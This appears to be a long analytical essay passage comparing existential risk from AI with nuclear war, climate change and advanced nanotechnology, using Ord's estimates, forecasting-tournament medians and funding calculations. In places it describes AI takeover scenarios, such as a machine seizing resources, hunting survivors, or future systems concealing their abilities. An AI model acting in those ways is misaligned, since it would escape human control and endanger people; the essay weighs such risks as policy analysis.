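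Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, doubt that faster progress in the laboratory means faster change outside it. Factory owners took about forty years to reorganise their factories around electric motors. In medicine, law and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI over decades and to stay in charge of it. They also distrust estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from, they consider these estimates guesses that look more precise than they are.

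This is a fair criticism of nearly every number above. Grace answers that governments can't avoid guessing, since any decision to regulate AI or leave it alone relies on a guess about what it will do. Slow adoption also offers less protection against what Christiano fears. He thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to control, without hospitals or law firms adopting it first. His main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is probably about whether a machine could gain that much power without years of practice in the outside world.

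Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01 per cent. He argues that language models will never reach human intelligence because they do not learn how the physical world works, and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. The first argument has lost some force, as has Bender and Hanna's claim that language models cannot reason, though these systems have succeeded mostly in mathematics and programming. The second argument does not address GiveWell's scenario, in which a machine takes resources to pursue some other goal.

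Three years without an AI takeover would count against Christiano, but only modestly. Suppose someone today thinks he and LeCun are equally likely to be right, and treats Christiano's figure as exactly 50 per cent. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, that person should still give Christiano's view a probability of about one in three, because Christiano thought there was an even chance of no takeover. If companies have taken the precautions he asked for, the absence of a takeover will be even weaker evidence about whether he was right.

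## AI compared with climate change and nuclear war

Most people who put numbers on the danger from AI, including several sceptics, think it deserves attention. Whether it deserves priority depends on how it compares with other dangers, and critics most often mention climate change and nuclear war. People rank the three differently partly because they measure different things. Some ask which is most likely to kill everyone, some ask which will probably kill the most people, and others ask which is most certain to do harm.

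### Ord's table

The best-known comparison is in Ord's book *The Precipice*. It gives his estimates of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. These are the main ones:

| Danger | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
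| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

On these figures, AI poses a hundred times the risk that nuclear war does. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his estimate for AI were three times too high and his estimate for nuclear war three times too low, AI would still pose about eleven times the risk.

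The blogger MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, was surprised by how small the margin of error was and thought some of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. He also found it unclear whether the AI figure covers only machines that seize power or also machines that obey a tyrant. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) questions Ord's total and rates climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases as bigger worries than rogue AI.

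A more sympathetic critic, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, reviewed the research on possible causes of human extinction in *Extinction of the human species* (2025). He thinks it reasonable to treat Ord's numbers as partly guesswork. He notes that a 2008 survey of specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, similar to Ord's total, and that most of that risk also came from new technology. But Ord's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute ran the survey, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

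Ranking dangers by guessed risk also tends to put the least understood ones near the top. Suppose six dangers each carry a true risk of 1 in 1,000. People can estimate three of them to within a factor of two, but their estimates of the others may be a hundred times too high or too low. One of the poorly understood dangers will probably top the list, with a figure far above the truth. This is a reason to put less trust in a hundredfold lead for AI over nuclear war when experts disagree much more about AI, though it doesn't show that Ord's figure for AI is too high.

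In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while some changes in AI had lowered its risk and others had raised it. Language models learn a great deal about human values from what people write, and governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded his earlier estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much.

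He has since become a little more confident about the order. In his book, he called the case for AI risk more speculative than the case for any other major risk he covered. In the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he said it was "certainly less speculative now" and that AI posed the greatest risk, especially this decade. He would not guess what the biggest risk would be in seventy years.

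### One group of forecasters, two rankings

The 2022 forecasting tournament allows a cleaner comparison, because the same superforecasters answered the same questions about AI and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives these medians for nuclear weapons:

| By 2100, nuclear weapons cause | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
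| The death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years | 4% | 8% |
| Human extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only about a fifth as likely to kill everyone. They would therefore prioritise nuclear war to prevent terrible disasters in general, but AI to prevent extinction.

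Dividing the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe suggests that roughly 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with roughly 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. Several superforecasters pointed out that a nuclear war would mostly hit the northern hemisphere and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. Survivors of a nuclear war could wait for the smoke to clear, but a hostile AI might keep hunting survivors or taking what they need.

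The tournament's specialists ranked AI first on both measures. But AI experts rated AI and nuclear experts rated nuclear weapons, so the comparison also reflects how worried each profession is about its own subject.

### What a nuclear war would do

Nuclear weapons kill at once through blast, fire and radiation, but the largest estimates of deaths come from famine. The theory of nuclear winter, which dates from the 1980s, has these steps:

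1. Bombs set fire to cities, factories and oilfields.
2. The fires lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out.
3. The soot blocks sunlight for years, so the Earth becomes colder and drier.
4. Harvests fail, even in countries that no bomb has hit.
5. Trade in food breaks down and people starve.

Brian Toon, who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, thinks the explosions in a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the damage to the climate and society ten times as many, according to the announcement of a lecture he gave at Stanford (CISAC, *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, 2026). Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States.

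A fairly small nuclear war could also damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports climate modelling in which such a war harmed the layer as much as a larger one between Russia and the United States.

Nobody can test these models, and scientists disagree about most of the steps. Reisner and colleagues (2019) found that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by the US Congress, found major uncertainties and gaps in the data at every stage between the explosions and their effects. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies committee wanted researchers to focus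 less on extreme cases and more on the full range of possible outcomes.

Famine estimates also depend on how people would respond. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks at how New Zealand could feed itself during a nuclear winter if all its trade stopped. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* plans balanced diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere. If governments prepared like this, fewer people would starve. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from the explosions.

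Some tournament participants were suspicious of nuclear winter models because many of the researchers had also campaigned for arms control. They admitted they had difficulty telling whether the campaigning had shaped the models or resulted from them. The same doubt applies to AI safety researchers who publish high estimates of AI risk.

Even if a nuclear war caused the estimated five billion deaths, about three billion people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh therefore thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. Ord knew of no scientific account of how a war with the arsenals of the time could kill everyone, but he expected the arsenals to grow. Arsenals had shrunk from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 by 2023.

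The chance of nuclear war is as uncertain as its effects. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on what people could eat after such a disaster, cites two models in which the risk of full-scale nuclear war is about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war by 2100 is a little over 50 per cent. Ord estimated the chance at 5 per cent in a century.

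The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does little to settle how high the risk is. If the risk had been a constant 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 81 years. Tournament participants who relied on past close calls, such as the Cuban missile crisis, had to guess how near each one had come to war.

### How hot it could get

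Climate change is already doing damage. The planet has warmed by 1.3°C, and a UN report has concluded that it will pass the 1.5°C limit in the Paris agreement (nuclear-news, *Cryosphere faces permanent damage when world overshoots 1.5C, scientists warn*, 2026). Some of the lost ice will not come back. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under existing policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their promises.

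The risk from a much hotter world depends on how much carbon people emit, how strongly the climate responds, and how much damage the heat does. Ord lowered his estimate because of news about the first two. Many of the most frightening predictions were based on the highest of four standard paths for emissions, and the world is now on course to land between the lowest two.

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Doubling alone would add about 1.2°C, but feedbacks such as extra water vapour increase this. For forty years the likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with roughly a 1 in 6 chance of more warming than that. The UN's climate panel has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C, and now puts the chance that sensitivity is below 5°C at 95 per cent. Mild and extreme warming have both become less likely, but existential risk comes mostly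 from the extremes.

Worse outcomes are possible. One model that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes predicts that certain cooling clouds would break up if carbon dioxide reached 1,300 parts per million, adding another 8°C of warming. The level today is about 430 and, at an increase of 3 parts per million a year, would take nearly three centuries to reach 1,300, though thawing permafrost could speed this up.

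Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that the worst outcomes of climate change, including extinction, were "dangerously underexplored". They also stressed that warming could worsen other threats, such as war. These are good reasons to do more research and to distrust any estimate that ignores warming's effect on other threats. But few researchers expect warming to kill everyone, because people live in almost every climate on Earth, and extinction would require that nowhere remain survivable. Both Ord and MacAskill concluded that the direct risk of extinction from warming is very low.

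Climate change could kill millions of people even if it is unlikely to cause extinction. The World Health Organization estimates that it will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from heat, hunger, malaria and diarrhoea. If that rate held from now until 2100, the total would be about 18 million. The economist Daniel Bressler, who counted only deaths linked to temperature, estimated 9 million by 2100 if warming reaches 2.4°C and 83 million if it reaches 4.1°C.

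### Where the order changes

The tournament's figures also give a rough minimum for the deaths to expect from AI and nuclear weapons. Extinction would kill eight billion people, and any lesser catastrophe in the tournament would kill at least 800 million. With the superforecasters' medians, the sums are:

- AI: 0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 800 million ≈ 44 million.
- Nuclear weapons: 0.074% × 8 billion + 3.93% × 800 million ≈ 37 million.

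The three dangers then rank as follows:

| Measure | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 1st: 0.38% | 2nd: 0.074% | 3rd: probably lower still |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 1st, narrowly: at least 44 million | 2nd: at least 37 million | 3rd: perhaps 10 to 20 million on the present path |
| Certainty of serious harm | 2nd: smaller disasters likely, takeover uncertain | 3rd: possibly none | 1st: already happening |
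| Strength of evidence | 3rd: experts dispute the basic mechanism | 2nd: the weapons exist, the famine is modelled | 1st: measurements and well-tested physics |

The ranking by expected deaths is the least secure. If a typical nuclear catastrophe killed two billion people instead of 800 million, as it might according to the famine models, the nuclear total would rise to about 84 million. If the risk of war is 1 per cent a year and a war killed 500 million, the total would be about 260 million. Under the specialists' estimates, however, the minimum is about 310 million deaths for AI and 100 million for nuclear weapons. Severe warming could also move climate change up the ranking.

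Strength of evidence is a different kind of measure, because weak evidence doesn't make a danger smaller. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* notes that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about an alien invasion. But the history of nuclear weapons shows why governments shouldn't wait for a proven mechanism. In the 2025 podcast, Ord recalled that for 38 years after 1945 nobody understood how a nuclear war could threaten all of humanity. People feared that it might, because the weapons were so much more powerful than any before them. The theory of nuclear winter later gave them a specific reason.

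Public bodies have mostly ranked AI alongside the older dangers. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the heads of several leading AI companies and many others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement goes further than the modest conclusion because it calls for priority, but it doesn't place AI first. It also leaves out climate change, which makes sense for a statement about extinction.

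The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has kept since 1947, combines these dangers in one warning. In January 2026 the Bulletin set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and cited uncontrolled AI along with nuclear weapons and climate change, according to the newsletter *Existential Risk*. The time is a committee's judgement and does not show how much AI contributed to it.

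A commission of 37 experts set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* compared 17 threats to health between 2025 and 2100 by how many years of healthy life people might lose to each. Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* that nuclear war and malicious use of AI ranked highest, above climate change. The AI category covers harm by people who use AI, for example to make biological weapons, so its high rank does not measure the risk of an AI takeover.

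### The next dollar

A funder also needs to know how much difference more money would make. Many funders compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, which can be defined so that they multiply:

- Importance is the good done by solving 1 per cent of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by a 1 per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases those resources.

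The product of a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness is the good that an extra dollar does. If two problems are equally important and tractable, but one receives a hundred times as much money, an extra dollar does a hundred times as much good on the one with less funding.

By this standard, climate change is not neglected. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023. Most of that was investment in things like solar farms and electric cars, which people also buy for other reasons. Charitable giving to cut emissions was closer to $10 billion.

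Private donors were spending only about $50 million a year on nuclear risk before the MacArthur Foundation withdrew. Ord says the foundation provided about 45 per cent of that, which would leave around $30 million. Charitable spending on AI safety was a little over $100 million in 2024, and has probably grown a good deal since.

Suppose AI safety now receives $300 million a year, ten times as much as nuclear risk, and that the two problems are equally tractable. The better use of a dollar then depends on how one measures importance:

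| Measure of importance | Importance of AI relative to nuclear war | Good done by a dollar on AI relative to nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's chance of existential catastrophe | 100 times | 10 times |
| Superforecasters' chance of extinction | 5 times | half |
| Superforecasters' minimum expected deaths | 1.2 times | about an eighth |

So a donor who trusts Ord should give to AI safety, while one who trusts the superforecasters should probably give to work on reducing nuclear risk. These calculations leave out government spending on arms control and AI companies' spending on the safety of their own products. Both amounts are large and hard to measure, and including them could change the result.

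The tournament's organisers gave participants a similar choice by asking how they would divide an extra $10,000 between the dangers. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. The organisers also asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything, and at the end of the tournament the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk. The superforecasters seem to have thought that nuclear war was the larger problem but AI was more neglected. The participants answered in 2022, when AI safety had less money and MacArthur's departure was recent.

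### Whether AI safety is still neglected

AI safety is much less neglected than it was in 2020, when its only major funder was spending under $30 million a year. The United States and Britain set up public institutes to test AI models in 2023, and the leading companies now have safety teams. Each extra dollar therefore adds proportionally less than it did when Greaves and MacAskill made their estimate.

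AI safety still looks neglected compared with the size of the danger or the money spent on building AI. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, about a thousand times what charities spend on safety. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord pointed out that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He thought the effort to prevent it was far too small.

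The weak point is tractability. Elga and colleagues, in a psychology experiment on dividing a budget between disasters, set out the problem in a useful form. If s is the chance of surviving a disaster without any spending, a is how much the whole budget would raise that chance, and v is the share of the budget it receives, the best division makes this product as large as possible:

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × …

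According to Elga (2025), people should consider both how likely each disaster is and how far spending can reduce it. In the experiment, participants' average allocations of money differed from the best ones.

With Ord's figures, s is 0.9 for AI and 0.999 for nuclear war. If the budget could remove half of the nuclear risk, it would raise s for nuclear war by 0.0005. Spending the same budget on AI would do as much good if it removed about one two-hundredth of the AI risk. This is why longtermists who accept figures like Ord's put AI first even when they doubt that safety research is very effective. But if the budget could remove only one five-hundredth of the AI risk, it should go to reducing the nuclear risk instead.

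Work on nuclear war and climate change has produced results. Arms control helped to remove most of the world's nuclear warheads, and Ord credits charitable work with helping to persuade the US government to agree to the New START treaty. Some useful measures remain untried. Experts surveyed for Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* thought that the risk of a nuclear catastrophe would fall by 20 per cent if nuclear states regularly checked their systems for ways a launch could happen by accident. Climate policy has kept emissions lower than they would otherwise have been, and its effect on the cost of solar panels can be measured.

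AI safety has no such record. Researchers can show that a method makes a model lie less often in a test, but not how much it lowers the chance of a takeover. Most leading companies are American, so voters in Britain or India can do little about them through their own laws. Even Ord admitted in the 2025 podcast that people like him had offered the public few good options. By July 2026 he was more specific, telling Wiblin that he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence and an agreement between the United States and China that each could verify.

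The lack of a record is a reason to start with research into which measures work, rather than spend hundreds of billions of dollars at once.

### How each danger affects the others

AI could make nuclear war more likely well before any machine could take over. Armed forces might use it to detect missiles, advise commanders or choose targets, which would leave people less time to notice a mistake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American attack was a false alarm. An automated system might have treated the warning as real. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

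The race to build AI could also increase the risk of nuclear war. Ord argued in the interview with Wiblin that China would have a strong reason to strike first if the United States seemed close to a system that could disable China's nuclear weapons. If so, preventing a race would reduce the risks from both AI and nuclear war. The Cold War offers some encouragement, because the two sides found a way to prove that they had destroyed bombers. They sawed them in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. AI negotiators will need an equally convincing form of proof for computer chips.

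AI also adds to global warming, though much less than transport or heavy industry does. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use nearly 3 per cent by 2030, which is a serious problem for places with strained power grids. AI might help to cut emissions by improving batteries or power networks, but nobody knows whether those cuts would be larger than the emissions it causes.

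These connections give longtermists a reason to care about nuclear war and climate change even if neither is likely to cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that a civilisation that has dealt with lesser catastrophes will have more resources and more practice at cooperating when it faces one that could end it. People recovering from a nuclear famine would be badly placed to make careful decisions about AI.

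### If dangerous AI is centuries away

All these rankings use forecasts for this century. Someone who is sure that no AI could take over before 2200 must set that risk at zero for this century, and nuclear war then ranks first for both extinction and expected deaths by 2100. AI can rank first again only if one also counts later centuries, when the danger would remain but people would have had far longer to work on it.

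The case for prioritising climate change strengthens most when we look further ahead. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit today will still be warming the planet in 2226, and the ice sheets will still be melting. The UN report that nuclear-news summarises sets a goal of bringing warming back below 1°C by 2150. Cutting emissions now is therefore a predictable way to help people in the twenty-third century. AI safety research done now might matter far more to them, but it could also be obsolete long before the first dangerous machine exists.

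## AI compared with advanced nanotechnology

The danger from AI may be centuries away, so advanced nanotechnology is a closer parallel than nuclear weapons or climate change, which already exist. Nobody has built advanced nanotechnology, experts disagree about whether anyone can, and in the 2000s several people who worried about AI worried at least as much about nanotechnology.

### A factory on a desk

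The word "nanotechnology" now covers much ordinary materials science, but the kind people feared is atomically precise manufacturing, in which programmable machines would build objects by placing molecules in exact positions. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who made the idea famous, imagines a "nanofactory" that could fit on a desk. It would take in molecules made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Tiny motors and conveyors would follow a data file, as a 3D printer does, to bring reactive molecules together in a set order and join the small parts into larger ones.

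Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists the targets Drexler set out in 1992. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory would build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each operation placed one atom, building the object would take about 5 × 10^15 devices working at once, and only machines of the same kind could plausibly make so many. Drexler therefore wanted factories that could double in number in the same 10,000 seconds. At that rate, one factory would become a billion in three and a half days, given enough energy and materials.

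Both of the outcomes people feared depend on this rapid growth. One is "grey goo", in which tiny machines that copy themselves escape and consume the living world. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined artificial bacteria that spread like pollen and destroy all life within days. Baum (2003) notes in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* that Drexler's book warned that such machines and AI both "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

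The other feared outcome is cheap weapons. Someone with one nanofactory could build more and then mass-produce weapons. Open Philanthropy's staff guessed that new drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium would be among the most worrying products. In 2002 Bostrom expected the technology to be harder to police than nuclear weapons, because it would need no rare isotopes or large plants. Two evenly matched rivals would also have strong reasons to arm quickly and, in a crisis, to strike first.

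### Joy's alarm and Drexler's second thoughts

Bill Joy read Drexler's book in the 1980s and enjoyed it, but physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when one of them told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers quite likely within twenty years. Nanomachines, robots and engineered organisms frightened him because all three could copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He called for giving up the most dangerous research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil disagreed, arguing in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were coming anyway and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better answer.

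In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler himself called the goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" (Drexler, 2004). He argued that a desktop factory is simpler and more efficient than a swarm of roaming replicators, so nobody has a practical reason to do the hard work of designing the swarm. He wished he had told people earlier to picture a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. By then he thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology while competing for wealth and power.

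This is a good reply to the fear of an accident, but it doesn't rule out deliberate misuse. Chris Phoenix, Drexler's co-author on the subject, thought it likely that somebody would eventually try to make grey goo, though both men expected other dangers to come first. Bostrom listed deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the causes of sudden extinction, and an accident with it sixth.

Drexler's correction also shows a difference from AI. A nanofactory has no goals, so the danger comes mostly from its owners. People who fear an AI takeover think the AI might do enormous harm even if its owners meant well.

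### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize in 1996, thought none of this would happen. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he answered the question of how soon such robots would appear with "never". He argued that a machine building with single atoms would need fingers to hold them, and that these fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go.

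In 2003 the two men argued it out in letters, which Baum introduced:

1. Drexler replied that his machines need no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes do, and each atom would stay bonded to its neighbours.
2. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and so can't make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern industry. If Drexler meant some other chemistry, he should say what it was.
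3. Drexler said that his factories contain no enzymes. Conveyors would do the job that water does in a cell, by bringing the right molecules together and keeping the wrong ones apart.
4. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably must be very short.

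Smalley's last objection was his strongest, because Drexler had calculations but few experiments. Still, it hardly proved that Drexler's proposed factories could never be built. According to Open Philanthropy, the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations in a 2006 review, but did not consider them a reliable way to predict what such factories could do.

### A tie in 2008

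In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report an informal poll of the participants, who gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the medians:

| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
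|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Going by median estimates, participants considered nanotechnology weapons and AI the joint most likely causes of extinction, each five times as likely as nuclear war. They rated nanotechnology weapons twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people. Like Drexler, they thought weapons were a much greater danger than accidents. For AI, the median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction were the same, which suggests that many participants thought an AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone.

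The estimates are not very reliable. Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers, although some may have meant zero, and warned that biases had probably affected the rest. Reason's *The End of Humanity* describes how the participants had been listening to talks about how billions of people might die, which can make disasters seem more likely. But the poll records what an interested and informed group believed. On these estimates, a donor who considered only the stakes and the probabilities would have had no reason to prioritise AI over nanotechnology.

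### What a funder found in 2015

Seven years later, Open Philanthropy reviewed whether to fund work on the problem. That same year GiveWell, with which it then worked closely, published its overview of AI risk. The review was brief and drew mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler, Phoenix and two physicists who were more sceptical. Its author had once worked with Drexler and relied heavily on Drexler's views because few other people had studied the subject.

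The interviewees generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version powerful enough to be dangerous might be possible within a decade, given plenty of money and agreement on how to proceed. The others thought it was further off. They believed that anyone following the field closely was very unlikely to be taken by surprise, unless a government developed the technology in secret.

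The subject was neglected. The largest of the three small organisations devoted to it had an income of about $814,000 in 2013. The US government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology but had no programme focused on the advanced kind. Yet Open Philanthropy could find little worth funding. Policy research seemed premature while scientists disagreed about whether the technology was possible. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda like those already written for AI, though he suggested designing nanofactories that could make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. Faster development might make the world safer or more dangerous. The review concluded that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk", and listed simply monitoring progress as one option.

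### One atom at a time

The twenty years Joy forecast for an assembler ended in 2020, and nobody had built one. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) describes a field still in its early stages, whose literature consists largely of older, speculative papers.

Experiments have since made some progress. In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, a sharp tip moves over a surface and can push atoms about. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) reports a method that uses specially made molecules as tools. Each molecule starts with an iodine atom capping one end. The researchers remove the iodine, bring the exposed end to a chosen spot on a piece of silicon, and pull off a single hydrogen atom. The hydrogen then caps the molecule, so it cannot be used again. In June 2026, researchers at the Canadian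 company CBN Nano Technologies reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that they could also add carbon atoms and remove silicon atoms at chosen positions.

These results count against Smalley's strongest claim, because mechanical positioning produced the intended reactions without enzymes or water. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* connects them to the old dispute, but it is a cryonics publication, and people who hope to repair frozen bodies have a stake in the technology. The list of working reactions is still short, and the technique is very far from factory production. At one atom a second, assembling a kilogram of carbon would take about 10^18 years.

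Concern about nanotechnology has faded too. In a later discussion in The Conversation, *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain*, Sandberg named nuclear war as the biggest direct threat and expected nanotechnology to become dangerous only further in the future, through "smart poisons" and arms races. Kruel still used nanotechnology as his example when he asked AI researchers to compare risks, but by 2020 Ord's table of existential risks did not list it separately.

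### Which should come first

Some people who feared both technologies thought the order of their arrival mattered more than the date of either. In 2002 Bostrom argued for getting superintelligence first. A superintelligent machine could speed up work on nanotechnology so much that there would be only a short period when someone could build destructive replicators but no one could stop them. It could also advise governments. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe, and humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway.

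Joy's essay suggests a further reason to worry about nanotechnology coming first. He expected that by about 2030, molecular electronics would produce computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000, enough to run intelligent machines. People might then have the computing power for AI before they knew how to control it.

An example shows what Bostrom's argument depends on. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk if people face it alone but only 1 per cent if a friendly superintelligence helps:

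- **Nanotechnology first:** 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent chance of surviving both.
- **AI first:** 0.9 × 0.99 = 89 per cent.
- **AI first, but hurrying doubles its risk:** 0.8 × 0.99 = 79 per cent.

Putting AI first is therefore better only if rushing doesn't make AI much more dangerous. With these figures, the advantage disappears once the risk from AI rises above about 18 per cent. The 1 per cent figure also assumes that the AI is on our side. A hostile AI could use nanotechnology as a weapon, and if several rivals had obedient AIs, each might design new weapons as fast as the others designed defences. If atomically precise manufacturing is impossible, there is no danger from it for AI to remove, and so no need to hurry for that reason.

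The claim about computing power has held up less well. AI developers got the computing power they needed from ordinary silicon chips, so holding back nanotechnology would not have held back AI. Bostrom also allowed for an exception to his preferred order. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy a human brain into a computer, and if that is a safer route to superintelligence than programming one from scratch, it might be better to develop nanotechnology first.

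AI has advanced much further than nanotechnology, though nobody has settled the argument. If AI speeds up chemistry and engineering enough, nanotechnology could arrive much sooner than its progress so far suggests, and the danger from nanotechnology would then be partly a danger from AI.

### Why attention moved to AI

In 2008, AI and advanced nanotechnology both met the condition in the simplest version of the argument, because informed people put the chance of extinction from each well above zero. They then differed because AI systems kept improving while nanotechnology advanced little, and because people found research to do on AI safety. The later surveys of AI risk came after this progress.

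Progress in each field partly reflects how much money went into it, so it is an imperfect measure of danger. Companies invested heavily in AI because it was useful at every stage, but a half-built nanofactory is worth very little. The physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would make the field of advanced nanotechnology grow significantly. He attributed its slow progress mainly to the difficulty of the science, while Drexler blamed the widespread belief that the goal was impossible.

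Early alarm may have contributed to that belief. Drexler described the goo so that people would weigh the dangers along with the benefits, but scientists then denied that his machines were possible, to protect their own work from being associated with it. Open Philanthropy heard that many people who study responsible innovation now treat the episode as a warning against dwelling on the distant future. The episode supports Hanson's worry about raising the alarm too soon, although following the same advice in 2008 would have meant ignoring AI as well.

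If dangerous AI were as far off as nanofactories seem to be, the comparison would support having a few people follow the field and look for useful work, with more funding if they found some. That may be enough for nanotechnology, because a microscope that moves single atoms is clearly far from a nanofactory. The same policy would be riskier for AI, because its abilities are harder to measure and future systems might conceal them.
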